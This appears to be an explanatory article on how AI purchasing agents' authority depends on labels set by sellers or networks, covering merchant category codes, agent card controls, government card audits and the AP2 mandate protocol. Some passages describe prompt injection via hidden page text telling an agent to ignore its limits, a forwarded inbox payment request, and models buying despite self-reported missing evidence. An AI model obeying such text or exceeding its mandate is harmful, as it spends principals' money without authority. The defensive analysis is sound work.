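# AI agents that rely on other parties' classifications to decide what they are authorised to do

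## How an agent's authority comes to depend on another party's labels

AI agents that shop, pay, call software tools or place trades on someone's behalf usually work under limits, and people tend to write those limits in categories such as ordinary purchases, equivalent goods or low-risk actions. A limit has no effect until somebody decides which category a particular item belongs to. Often the seller of the item, the provider of the tool or another agent decides, and by choosing the category that party can widen what the agent may do without changing its instructions. Researchers have seldom studied this dependence directly, so the evidence comes mostly from related subjects, including access control in computer security, payment systems, procurement and finance.

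Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to "reorder ordinary office supplies". A supplier has listed a $900-a-year software subscription under office supplies in its catalogue. The agent finds the listing and places the order because the heading matches the instruction.

The office is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. Its *mandate* is the record of what it has authorised the agent to do and within what limits. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that the principal must be able to revoke the mandate. The supplier is the *counterparty*, the party on the other side of the agent's action. The heading on the subscription is its *label*, the category someone has assigned to an item, merchant, tool or action. The supplier chose the label from a *taxonomy*, a set of defined categories.

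The supplier's choice of heading is an ordinary one. The accounting program QuickBooks has a default expense category called "Office supplies & software", which Fit Small Business' *List of QuickBooks Expense Categories* (2025) describes as covering paper, pens, printer ink and software subscriptions. In *What Category Do I Put This In?* (2023), a customer on the QuickBooks forum, johnh35, reported that the program automatically suggested this category for online software, and another user replied that it was fine. But a bookkeeping guide from the University of Michigan puts paper and pens under office supplies, and Microsoft 365 and Zoom under software subscriptions or office expenses. Both lists are sensible ways to keep books, but neither was drawn up to limit what an agent may buy.

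### Four roles

The purchase involves four roles, and one party can hold several of them. Someone writes the taxonomy, and a *labeller* assigns a label to the particular item. An *evaluator*, which may be a person or a system, compares the label with the mandate and allows or refuses the action. Someone also bears the loss if the label was wrong. In the office example, the supplier writes the taxonomy and assigns the label, the agent evaluates, and the office bears the loss, at least initially.

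In computer security, writing rules, supplying facts and making decisions have long been separate jobs. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe systems in which administrators manage the policies, an "attribute provider" supplies facts about users and files, and a "policy decision point" computes whether to permit a request. They warn that if someone gives a user the wrong attribute, "whether through complacency, error, delay, or malice, the result is the same": the system grants access that it should not. They also observe that needs other than security often determine what information is attached to files. The same is true of an expense category that an agent reuses as a spending limit.

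Hu and colleagues note that a file's owner or custodian typically labels it, and that the person asking for access must not be able to alter the label. Inside an organisation, this arrangement protects confidential files because their owners suffer if the labels are too lax. That protection does not carry over to shopping, where sellers label their own goods and a broad label helps them sell more.

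Other fields divide the roles differently. For payment cards, the label is a merchant category code, a four-digit number that identifies the merchant's line of business but not the goods bought. The provider of a software tool may write the annotation that describes the tool as harmless. Shopping protocols, procurement systems, chains of agents and investment mandates have their own arrangements. The party that can widen an agent's authority is not always the one that bears the consequences of a mistake.

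### Effective scope and intended scope

Some notation makes the dependence exact. Let x be an action the agent could take, such as buying one catalogue item, and let l(x) be its label. The mandate contains a set A of allowed labels, and the rule permits x when l(x) is in A. The *effective scope* is the set of actions that the agent can in fact take under this rule:

E = {x : l(x) ∈ A}

The *intended scope*, I, is the set of actions the principal would accept as falling within the mandate. Overreach is E \ I, the actions in E but outside I. Wrongly refused actions are I \ E. The principal chooses A and the labeller chooses l, so when the supplier moves a product to another heading, E changes without any change to A.

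An invented catalogue of ten items shows both errors. The mandate allows one label, office supplies.

| Item | Price | Supplier's label | Would the manager accept it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Printer paper | $40 | Office supplies | Yes | Rightly permitted |
| 2. Pens | $15 | Office supplies | Yes | Rightly permitted |
| 3. Toner | $90 | Office supplies | Yes | Rightly permitted |
| 4. Sticky notes | $10 | Office supplies | Yes | Rightly permitted |
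| 5. Software subscription, one year | $900 | Office supplies | No | Overreach |
| 6. Gift cards | $200 | Office supplies | No | Overreach |
| 7. Laptop | $1,900 | Office supplies | No | Overreach |
| 8. Hand soap | $12 | Cleaning products | Yes | Wrongly refused |
| 9. Whiteboard markers | $18 | School and art materials | Yes | Wrongly refused |
| 10. Espresso machine | $350 | Kitchen appliances | No | Rightly refused |

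Here E = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} and I = {1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9}, so items 5, 6 and 7 are overreach and items 8 and 9 are wrongly refused. Only three of the seven permitted items are overreach, but if the agent bought one of each permitted item, those three would account for $3,000 of the $3,155 it spent, or about 95%. The number of mislabelled items can therefore be a poor measure of the money at stake.

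Other limits shrink E, but the agent still depends on labels. A cap of $500 per order would block the subscription and the laptop but allow the gift cards. If the supplier then billed the subscription at $75 a month, each charge would fall under the cap, though the total for the year would still be $900. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives a similar example, in which a system records that a user authorised up to $500 on office supplies but not whether that covered bundled subscriptions, an unfamiliar merchant or a premium substitute. Whether such a record gives the agent legal authority is a separate question.

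The set I is harder to determine than E because what a principal accepts seldom follows category lines. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) came close to measuring it. Fifteen people played a shopper with a given history and chose, in up to 270 fashion and hotel cases, the furthest step they would let an agent take: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically, which corresponds to I. From a favourable starting case, the researchers varied the evidence about the product, whether the buyer could return it, its price against the shopper's own ceiling, and the urgency of the offer. Items in the same category drew opposite answers, and most judgements were "confirm first". Participants also disagreed, though a simple model fitted to 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79. Although the participants were role-playing and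 spent none of their own money, the result suggests that no choice of A will make E equal to I for a typical shopper, since A can only sort items by label. A real system also needs a way to handle the many "confirm first" cases.

Security researchers formalised the widening problem two decades before shopping agents. In *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (2003), Li, Winsborough and Mitchell studied "trust management", a form of access control in which one party's rules can refer to groups that another party defines. In their example, a system administrator gives access to managers, and to employees whom managers nominate, but relies on the personnel department to define who is a manager. Eve, an outsider who starts without access, can gain it without any change to the administrator's rules if the personnel department adds her to the managers. Li and colleagues call the guarantee against such widening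 "bounded safety", which means that no changes the other parties can make will give access to anyone outside a given set. For their policy language, an algorithm can test this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the policy.

When the test is applied to the office, E could reach the whole catalogue, including the espresso machine, if the supplier relabelled at will, because nothing in the mandate constrains l.

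In the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) state a condition close to E ⊆ I. Every effect that the controls allow, once translated into the terms of the approved policy, must be one that the policy permits. This condition is weaker than E ⊆ I because the approved policy can misstate what the principal wants. Labels enter at the translation step, which the supplier performs in the office case. Under the supplier's translation, the subscription order meets the condition. Zhou and Zhang explicitly say that a correct check is insufficient when it runs on an incorrect description of the action.

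### Three sources of overreach

Items 5, 6 and 7 are all in E \ I, but for different reasons. To distinguish these reasons, let T(c) be the set of items that belong to category c under the labeller's definitions, and let P(c) be the set of items that belong to c under the definitions the principal relied on when setting the mandate.

A label is *false* when the item has label c but lies outside T(c). The gift cards are an example if the supplier's own definition of office supplies excludes them. E is the same whether the supplier lied or a clerk picked the wrong line in a menu. An auditor can detect the error from the item and the supplier's definitions alone.

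*An honest label can come from a taxonomy with different boundaries*, so that the item lies in T(c) but outside P(c). The subscription is an example if the supplier's list resembles the QuickBooks default and the office keeps its books by the Michigan guide. *Integrity Constraints in Trust Management* (Etalle and Winsborough, 2005) gives an abstract example in which A accepts as an "expert" anyone B considers one. A expects experts to hold a doctorate but has no control over whether B's do. An audit of B's list against B's own standard would find no error, so someone has to compare the two definitions to find the mismatch. Differences between taxonomies also produce wrongful refusals. Hu and colleagues mention an organisation whose "Job Lead" is another organisation's "Task Lead". Until someone maps one title to the other, the second organisation's system has no basis for treating the roles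 as equivalent.

*A label can be correct for a category that the principal understood more narrowly.* The item is then in both T(c) and P(c) but outside I. The Michigan guide counts a laptop under $2,500 as office supplies, so an office and a supplier that both follow it agree that the $1,900 laptop qualifies. The manager who said "ordinary office supplies" was thinking of paper and toner, but somebody dropped the word "ordinary" when turning the sentence into A = {office supplies}. Zhou and Zhang describe the same kind of loss in an email system, where a user gives permission to send one summary to one named person, but the credential grants a general permission to send mail.

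Two parties can honestly read the same word quite differently. In 1957 a Swiss company ordered frozen chicken from a New York seller and received older birds, fit for stewing. In *Frigaliment Importing Co., Ltd., v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.*, Judge Henry Friendly (1960) began with the question "what is chicken?" The buyer said the word meant a young bird for broiling and frying, the seller said it meant any bird of the genus that met the specifications, and Friendly noted that dictionaries supported both. The label on the crates was correct in one ordinary sense of the word, and the seller won because the buyer could not prove that the contract used the narrower sense.

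If the principal relied on some set of definitions, every instance of overreach under a category rule falls under exactly one of these headings. Many principals will not have relied on any. An office manager who has never looked at a category list has no P(c), so a dispute over the subscription looks much like a dispute over the laptop, in that the label was defensible but the manager meant something else. Better auditing will not settle such a dispute, because only the principal can say what the instruction covered.

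### Neighbouring failures

An injection attack is one of three better-known failures that can end in the same unwanted purchase. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a product page might contain hidden text telling the agent to ignore its limits and buy the annual plan. The attack changes the agent's instructions, whereas a label supplies a fact that the agent needs to follow its existing ones. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this distinction with an agent sending a report to an approved partner. A trusted directory may supply the partner's address, but a request in a retrieved document to send a copy to someone else is an attempt to expand the agent's permission.

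Labels do not fit neatly into that scheme, because a label is a piece of evidence that has the effect of a permission. Zhou and Zhang discuss a source that is allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer carries almost no information, but it can still cause confidential data to be sent outside the organisation. A category chosen from a fixed list is the same kind of answer, and a filter that strips commands from incoming text would not stop it because it contains no commands.

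An agent can also exceed its limits even when it has the relevant facts. Shimizu and colleagues tested sixteen language models as delegated shoppers and had each model report on the state of the evidence alongside its choice. Models made purchases even when their own reports marked the evidence as missing. Better labels would not fix this fault, which lies in how the model uses information it already has. The agent in the office example, by contrast, follows its rule exactly.

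The third related problem is the *confused deputy*, a program that uses its authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting for two parties, with authority from each, and having no way to indicate which authority it was using.

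The same pattern occurs in AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices and a message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit on its task, and the finance agent, which has a valid credential, makes the payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes part of this vulnerability to models' implicit trust in whatever they receive from upstream, since developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The paper discusses requests, but models might well trust labels in the same way.

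*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a case in which the agent has permission to use a resource but the user giving the command does not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask an agent for everyone's salaries. The subscription does not fit this definition, because the office is free to buy software and the agent is not using anyone else's authority. The error was in the description of the product. A supplier that mislabels on purpose is closer to Hardy's user, because it gets the agent to spend money that the supplier could not have taken itself.

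Hardy proposed a remedy that is relevant to both problems. It uses "capabilities", references that identify a particular file and authorise writing to it in one step, so that no name has to pass through a separate permission check. The purchasing equivalent is a mandate that lists exact product numbers. E would then stay the same however often the supplier relabelled its catalogue. But the office would have to write the list and revise it whenever a product changed, which is the work it hoped to avoid by saying "office supplies".

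### Why agents rely on supplied labels

A seller usually knows its product best. It knows whether a box contains toner for a given printer and whether a subscription renews automatically, while the agent has only the catalogue page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that holds the agent's task fixed and varies the seller, tests whether a seller's own statements are enough to determine whether an offer meets a buyer's mandate. In its opening example, an agent has read everything on a hotel's page for certain dates and still cannot tell whether the stay fits the budget. An agent that refused all information from sellers would have the same problem with every purchase.

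Checking also costs money. Suppose that checking a label takes $2 worth of a person's time, that one label in 200 leads to an unwanted purchase, and that the office then loses the full price. The expected loss from not checking is the price divided by 200, so a check pays for itself only when the price is above $400. On these invented figures, it is reasonable to accept the label on a box of pens but check the one on a $900 subscription. Shimizu and colleagues point out that an agent which always asks for confirmation hands the work of oversight back to the human. They also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone, which suggests that people want to keep some of that work.

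The error rate is the weak point in the arithmetic. One in 200 may be accurate for a supplier that has nothing to gain from how the buyer's agent reads its headings. But once a supplier knows that agents buy anything with a certain label below a certain price, it has a financial reason to apply that label, and errors will tend to be concentrated among the items that nobody checks.

Etalle and Winsborough propose a safeguard that takes less work than checking every item. A keeps accepting B's experts but registers the constraint that they must have doctorates, and the system notifies A when B adds someone without one. A can then make an exception or stop trusting B's list. An office could similarly ask for an alert whenever something classified as office supplies renews automatically, which would catch the subscription but not the gift cards.

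## Payment cards limited by merchant category

The owner of a payment card can limit it to certain types of business, and the bank that issued it then refuses charges from any other type. Employers have long restricted staff cards in this way, and payment companies now sell the same control for cards that AI agents use. The bank identifies the type of business by its merchant category code. This code describes the seller, so everything sold in a shop has the same code.

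### Who assigns the code

The codes follow an international standard, ISO 18245. The current edition, ISO's *Retail financial services* (2023), defines codes for types of business and leaves others to decide when they must be used. The card networks make that decision. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) requires acquirers, the banks that process card payments for merchants, to give each merchant the correct code, and lets Visa demand corrections. US government auditors sometimes write that merchants select their own codes. This is compatible with Visa's rule, because a bank learns what a new merchant sells largely from the merchant.

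A merchant with several lines of business can use a code for each, or it can put all its sales under the code for the line with the highest sales volume. In one of Visa's examples, a shop sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs. Books bring in the most money, so the bookshop code is correct for every sale, including the CDs.

Under this rule, a shop's category code can be correct by the network's definition even when most of the shop's sales fall outside that category. If a shop has two lines of business, just under half its sales can fall outside. If it has five lines of nearly equal size, the largest may account for little more than 20% of sales, so almost 80% can fall outside.

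In the notation used for the office catalogue, let m(x) be the merchant that sells item x and let c(m) be that merchant's code. Then l(x) = c(m(x)), so all items a merchant sells under one code have the same label. E therefore consists of whole shops, or whole departments where a shop uses several codes. If a shop sells software and headsets under one code, no choice of A can admit the software and exclude the headsets.

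The card networks introduced the codes in the 1970s to set fees, according to *Seeing like a network*, an article by Zmuda, an engineer at the payments company Increase. A jewellery shop carries more fraud risk than a bakery, so its card payments cost more to process. Fees set this way depend on the type of shop and very little on what the customer buys, so there was little reason for the codes to distinguish between purchases at the same shop.

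Visa does require separate codes in some cases. A florist inside a hotel needs its own code if it has its own name, area or till. A petrol station must code sales at the pump separately from other sales. A merchant must also use a separate code for any line of business that Visa classes as "high integrity risk", such as online gambling or online pharmacy sales. An online gambling merchant must use the gambling code for all its transactions, even if gambling is a sideline. The rules therefore help a card owner who wants to block gambling more than one who wants to allow only software.

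### An authorisation on an agent's card

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* is a service through which businesses issue cards to AI agents. In its documentation's example of a travel-booking agent, the owner creates a virtual card that works only at airlines and hotels. The owner can also cap spending, and Stripe's sample settings allow $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month.

When the agent tries to pay, Stripe sends a request to the owner's server before the charge goes through. In the sample request, a merchant called Acme Supplies in San Francisco asks for $99 under code 5045, which covers wholesalers of computers and software. The request also includes the notes the owner attached to the card about which agent holds it, which customer order it serves and which merchant the owner expected, but it does not list the goods.

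The server then has two seconds by default to approve or decline. If it doesn't respond in time, Stripe applies the card's preset rules. An owner who plans a careful server check but leaves the preset rules loose will therefore have only those rules whenever the server is too slow.

A program can compare a code with a list in two seconds, but a person hardly has time to read a message and think about it. So if the owner wants the agent to confirm first, as the shoppers in the study by Shimizu and colleagues usually did, the server has to decline the charge, ask someone, and let the agent try again.

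The merchant's side supplies the name, amount and code in the request, while the owner supplies the notes. A server that checks only whether the code is on the permitted list relies entirely on the merchant's side for the category. If it also compares the merchant's name with the one in the notes, it uses something the principal decided in advance. Stripe lists both checks among common patterns, along with checks on the expected budget, the number of recent attempts and signs of fraud.

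Zmuda describes a similar system at Increase, where the card's owner has about four seconds to respond. Zmuda advises developers to treat the merchant category code as "a strong hint rather than a verdict", and to record the code and the decision for every charge so that they can spot a miscoded merchant from the pattern.

Other companies set the limits differently. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions*, a page about the cards that this expense-management company offers for agents, lists thirteen codes under which an agent cannot buy. They cover:

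- gambling, dating services and cigar shops;
- pharmacies and drug wholesalers;
- two kinds of telemarketing, and sellers of continuing subscriptions;
- securities brokers, financial institutions and sellers of near-cash such as money orders;
- digital games, and computer network and information services.

Ramp gives no source for the list, but the same thirteen codes make up Visa's list of high-integrity-risk categories. Visa includes the code for computer network services only because of sites that sell access to stored files, and the code for digital games only because of games that involve wagers. But Ramp blocks both codes outright, so an agent that needs web hosting may be unable to pay an ordinary host.

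Ramp's cards also do not support charges that a merchant starts by itself, which rules out most subscriptions. In the office example, this would stop the supplier from billing the $900 software subscription monthly, whatever its code. Mercury provides business banking services, and its help page *Agent cards* describes no category control. Mercury's cards rely on spending limits that only a person can change.

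### A "software only" card in three kinds of shop

Suppose the office gives its agent a card for software, with a limit of $500 per purchase. The card permits two merchant category codes, 5734 (computer software stores) and 5817 (digital applications other than games). The purchases below are invented, but the codes are real.

| Purchase | Price | Seller and code | Does the office want it? | Outcome |
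|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting program | $120 | Marketplace, 5262 (marketplaces) | Yes | Wrongly refused |
| Design program | $240 | Software reseller, 5734 | Yes | Rightly permitted |
| Headset | $180 | Same software reseller, 5734 | No | Overreach |
| Antivirus licence | $60 | Office-supply chain, 5943 (stationery and office supplies) | Yes | Wrongly refused |
| Desk | $400 | Furniture shop miscoded as 5734 | No | Overreach |

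The office wanted $420 worth of software, but the card allowed $240 worth. The card also allowed $580 worth of other goods, about 71% of everything it permitted.

The office's hardest choice is whether to allow purchases from the marketplace. Visa allows a marketplace that sells many lines of goods to use code 5262 for all of them. If the office adds 5262 to its list, the agent can buy the accounting program and anything else on the site for up to $500. Checking the seller's name may not help, because Visa also lets a marketplace show only its own name on the transaction. The office's server would then receive no information identifying the goods or the business that sold them.

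Software is the reseller's largest line, so its code is correct and an audit of it would find nothing wrong. The office misread 5734 as "this purchase is software", when the network defines it as "this merchant mainly sells software". A second code for hardware would distinguish the headset from software purchases, but Visa leaves that choice to the merchant and its bank unless the hardware business has, for example, its own name or till.

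The furniture shop's label is false, and an audit would catch it. Perhaps the business used to sell software and nobody updated the code. Zmuda uses electric-vehicle chargers to explain how such errors can last. Companies that issued fuel cards could restrict them to the code for automated fuel pumps. When charging stations spread, they had no code of their own and some merchants' banks filed them under utilities, so a driver's card could be declined while legitimately charging a company vehicle. The card networks later introduced a code for charging, 5552, but the merchant's bank often has to reclassify each station and change the settings on its payment terminal, and the station's owner gains nothing by starting that process.

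The purchases in these examples can go through without anyone deceiving the agent. A dishonest merchant could lie to its bank about its business, but an outdated code is enough for the desk purchase to go through, and the headset purchase goes through even though the merchant's code is correct.

### What audits of government cards found

US government agencies have limited staff cards by merchant category for years, and their inspectors general audit the results. Because the cardholders were people, these audits show how the codes and controls work in practice but are not direct evidence of how AI agents behave.

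In 2018 the inspectors general of 20 agencies published a joint review of purchase cards. The agencies' cardholders had made about 1.8 million purchases, worth $941 million, in six months. The inspectors used data-analysis tools to pick out risky transactions, including those that had prohibited or questionable merchant codes, included sales tax or looked like one purchase split in two. They tested 1,255 of these transactions, and 501 (40%) did not comply with the rules. Because the inspectors chose transactions that already looked suspicious, this figure does not estimate the error rate for all government purchases.

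The most significant problem involved questionable merchants, such as caterers and florists, where a purchase can be legitimate but often needs approval. The evidence on prohibited codes is less clear. Government Executive's *Multi-Agency Review Finds No Examples of Fraudulent Use of Government Charge Cards* (2018) reports 277 purchases from blocked categories for which employees had failed to get the approval they needed, but it also reports that the inspectors found no specific violations. The 277 purchases may therefore be suspicious transactions rather than confirmed failures. The figure does suggest that a "blocked" category often remained usable.

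The inspectors recommended better training, policies, separation of duties and supervisory review, according to the *Report on the Government Purchase Card Initiative*, a summary from GSA SmartPay, the government's charge-card programme.

The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Department of the Interior's Internal Controls for Purchase Cards* (2016) covered transactions from the 2014 fiscal year. The department routinely restricted 17 merchant category codes, and one of its bureaus, the Fish and Wildlife Service, restricted another 49. The auditors still found 28 of the bureau's transactions under codes on its own restricted list. In 15 cases, nobody had applied the restriction to the card. The other 13 were under the codes for duty-free shops and public golf courses. The bureau had included those codes in its block, but the charges still went through, and the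 auditors do not explain why.

The same auditors found merchants whose codes did not match what they had sold:

| Code on the transaction | What the department bought | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Office supplies, in nine transactions | $2,392.22 |
| Fines, payable to a city police department | Cleaning at a recreation site | $1,500 |
| Dental services | Medical examinations for firefighters, in four transactions | $604 |
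| Cigar store | Carpet cleaning | $1,525 |
| Sports promotion | A geological conference in Switzerland | $666.45 |

All of these were valid expenses, so any harm from the wrong codes would have come from refused purchases. *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, part of the Defense Department's purchase-card procedures, lists "Fines" among the codes that the department's bank declines automatically. A defence employee would have needed special approval to buy the same office supplies from the same merchant.

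The Interior auditors chose transactions to examine by looking for restricted codes, so their findings don't show how often wrong codes let improper purchases through. If a casino had carried the code for a stationery shop, its charges would probably not have entered the sample. The method finds legitimate purchases that were given restricted codes, but it misses the errors that matter most for an agent's authority, where a permitted code lets the agent make an improper purchase.

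Audits also show how A, the list of permitted codes, grows. The National Archives (NARA) lets cardholders buy under a standard set of codes, and they must request any others by email. In the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), auditors examined 24 purchases under non-standard codes and found that for 19 of them the agency had not obtained enough information to justify adding the code. An added code stays on the card until someone removes it, and the agency had no process for reviewing or removing codes, so a cardholder who needed a food shop for one event could keep buying from food shops indefinitely.

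The Defense Department has stricter procedures for overriding a block. The cardholder must name the merchant, the item, the exact amount and the reason, and an official restores the block after the purchase. But when a charge fails because the merchant has the wrong code, the cardholder asks the bank which code would let it through and then discusses changing the card's controls. This procedure adjusts the card to fit the error instead of correcting the merchant's code. An agent's owner would be tempted to do the same, because changing a setting takes a minute and correcting another company's code may take weeks.

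### From shops to items: health spending accounts

Administrators of two kinds of US health spending account, flexible spending arrangements and health reimbursement arrangements, faced the same problem and found a way to label the goods. Employees use these accounts to pay medical costs with untaxed money. In return for the tax break, the plan has to establish that each payment went to medical care.

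The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first accepted cards for these accounts in Revenue Ruling 2003-43 (2003). The cards worked only at medical merchants such as doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. Some charges, such as those that matched a fixed copayment, needed no further proof, but many others required a receipt. The merchant code did not reliably show what people had bought, because a pharmacy sells shampoo and magazines as well as medicine, and a supermarket that sells medicine has a grocery code.

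IRS Notice 2006-69 (2006) approved an alternative called an inventory information approval system. Suppose a customer brings bandages for $12, a thermometer for $18, a magazine for $9 and shampoo for $7 to the till. The shop's system compares each item's stock number with a list of eligible products. The bandages and thermometer qualify, so the system charges $30 to the health card, and the customer pays the other $16 another way. A rule based on merchant codes would have allowed all $46 at a pharmacy and nothing at a supermarket.

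Later notices required most general shops to adopt the system in order to accept the cards. Notice 2007-2 gave supermarkets, discount stores and wholesale clubs until the end of 2007 to do so, and Notice 2008-104 gave pharmacies until the end of June 2009.

A pharmacy branch is also exempt from using the system if at least 90% of its gross receipts in the previous tax year came from medical items. This exemption still relies on a merchant-level label, but a much stricter one than a merchant category code. At most 10% of the branch's sales can fall outside the category, compared with almost 80% in the five-line shop.

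The IRS decides what kinds of expense count as medical care but does not publish a list of eligible barcodes. An industry body, the Special Interest Group for IIAS Standards (SIGIS), maintains the list of eligible products and certifies participating shops. Its members include retailers, card networks and companies that administer benefits. Individual shops therefore do not choose how products are classified, although shops as a group have a say in SIGIS's decisions.

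The shop's system still applies the label at the moment of sale. The shop has to load each new version of the list, match it to its own stock numbers, scan the right item and add up the total correctly. Certification makes errors in this process less likely. The card's issuer receives the eligible total but does not see the basket, so it cannot tell whether the shop marked a magazine as a bandage. The shop or its payment processor must keep itemised records, so someone can find the error later.

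Changing a shared list can also change what every card that uses it can buy. From 2011, US law required a prescription before these accounts could pay for most over-the-counter medicines. The CARES Act, a 2020 pandemic relief law, removed that requirement and made menstrual products eligible. As the list changed, E grew on every card that used it, without any cardholder changing a setting. Legislators made this change in public, which is easier to accept than a supplier editing its catalogue.

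One list of eligible items can serve every health account because tax law gives them all the same definition of medical care. A similar list would be hard to write for "ordinary office supplies", because offices disagree about whether software or a laptop belongs on it and no authority settles the question. Purchasing systems attach codes to goods, but the supplier often chooses the code. Signed shopping mandates can also describe the items an agent may buy, though the merchant again does much of the checking.

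### The case for category limits

Category limits take almost no work to set up, unlike item-level approval. Item-level approval for health accounts needed government notices, an industry body, a product list and changes to shops' checkout systems. A card owner can restrict an agent to airlines and hotels with two lines of settings, because nearly every merchant that takes cards already has a category code.

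The limits also work outside the AI model. If hidden instructions on a web page or the model's own bad decision lead an agent to try to buy gambling credit, the card's issuer still declines the payment when the merchant's category code is blocked. Mercury applies the same principle to its spending limits. An agent can read the number of a card that a person has assigned to it, but it cannot raise that card's limit or unfreeze it.

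Merchants have less control over their category codes than over their own catalogues. The supplier in the office example could move a subscription to another catalogue heading in seconds, but it would have to involve its bank, which answers to the card network, to change its merchant code. The bank is not neutral, since it earns money from the merchant, but its involvement makes a sudden change aimed at one buyer's agent much less likely.

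For these reasons, category limits are better at keeping an agent away from a few dangerous kinds of business than at confining it to one harmless kind. The rules require separate codes for many of the dangerous kinds, and wrongly refusing a purchase from one of them usually does little harm. A "software only" list, by contrast, depends on the correct classification of thousands of ordinary shops with mixed stock.

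An amount cap limits the damage when the code is wrong, as an audit of military travel cards, also held by people rather than AI agents, shows. The Defense Department's monitoring system flagged casino transactions by merchant name, and one of the names was Global Cash Access, a company that ran cash machines in casinos. The company changed its name to Everi, and nobody updated the rule. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025) found that over 15 months the system failed to flag 1,666 transactions with the company, worth almost $238,000. Merchant codes might not have helped, because Visa's rules give cash machine withdrawals their own code, which does not identify the building where the machine stands.

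An Air Force member made 23 transactions at two casinos, totalling $10,633.27. The bank then declined nine more, worth $3,567.41, because they exceeded the credit limit. The limit worked without anyone having to know what the money was for, but only after more than $10,000 had gone through.

A cap on each purchase is easy to get around by splitting the purchase. The National Archives auditors found two payments for a single truck shipment, made one minute apart on the same card, for $3,209.77 and $2,584.94. Each was below the card's limit of $5,000 per purchase, but they totalled $5,794.71. An agent could do the same thing without intending to evade the limit, because a seller splits an order into two invoices. A monthly cap limits total spending even when purchases are split. With Stripe's sample limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month, the agent can spend at most $1,000 in a month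 even if every merchant has the wrong code.

The final bill can still exceed the cap, because the cap applies to the amount the merchant requests at authorisation. In Stripe's example, the owner's card authorises $75 and the merchant later collects $92, leaving the owner to dispute the extra $17.

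## Shopping mandates that the merchant checks

A card limited by merchant category restricts an agent to certain kinds of shop, while the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol started by Google, can restrict it to particular products. The user approves a signed mandate that lists the acceptable items and merchants and sets a spending limit, and the agent presents this mandate when it buys. A wallet or similar service checks the spending limit. The merchant checks the items, which it identifies by product numbers that it usually assigned itself.

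Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August 2026, and there appears to be no later version.

### A purchase made while the user is away

The main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. The *shopping agent* finds products and places the order. The *Trusted Surface* is a screen, for example in a wallet app, that shows the user a proposed mandate and obtains consent. The *credential provider* supplies the means of payment. The merchant sells the goods, and the *merchant payment processor* handles its payments. The designers expect the shopping agent to run on a language model, but they forbid the Trusted Surface from using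 one. All checks must run in deterministic code, even if the party making them uses a model for other work.

A mandate starts out *open*, meaning it sets limits on a future purchase. The agent *closes* it by tying it to one order. Each purchase involves two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method, and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

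In the documentation's sample purchase, an agent buys a pair of limited-edition gold trainers:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate that lists one product and one merchant, and an open Payment Mandate with a limit of $200 per payment.
2. The Trusted Surface shows both drafts to the user, confirms the user's identity (by fingerprint, say) and has them signed. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. In the sample they expire after an hour. The user then leaves.
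3. The agent puts the trainers in a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout. This gives the product's ID, title and price ($199), the total, and the shipping and return policies.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with the limits in the open one. The price is under $200 and the merchant is on the list, so it releases a payment token.
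6. The merchant receives the token and both Checkout Mandates. It verifies the signatures, confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout, and tests the checkout against the user's constraints.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two signing arrangements. In the first, the user signs with a credential from a bank or another issuer that the merchant trusts. In the second, which the sample uses, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf, so the user does not need a signing key. The merchant trusts that company to have obtained the user's consent first.

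The checks rely on facts from different parties:

| Question | Who checks | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user approve these limits? | Every party that receives a mandate | The signature made through the Trusted Surface |
| Are the payee and amount within the limits? | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network | The agent's closed Payment Mandate |
| Are these the listed items, in the listed quantities? | Merchant | The merchant's own checkout |
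| Does the payment belong to this checkout? | Merchant payment processor | The hash of the checkout |

The credential provider cannot check the items because it receives only the hash of the checkout, a restriction meant to keep the user's shopping private. The merchant therefore both labels the goods, as the supplier did in the office example, and evaluates the order, as the agent did.

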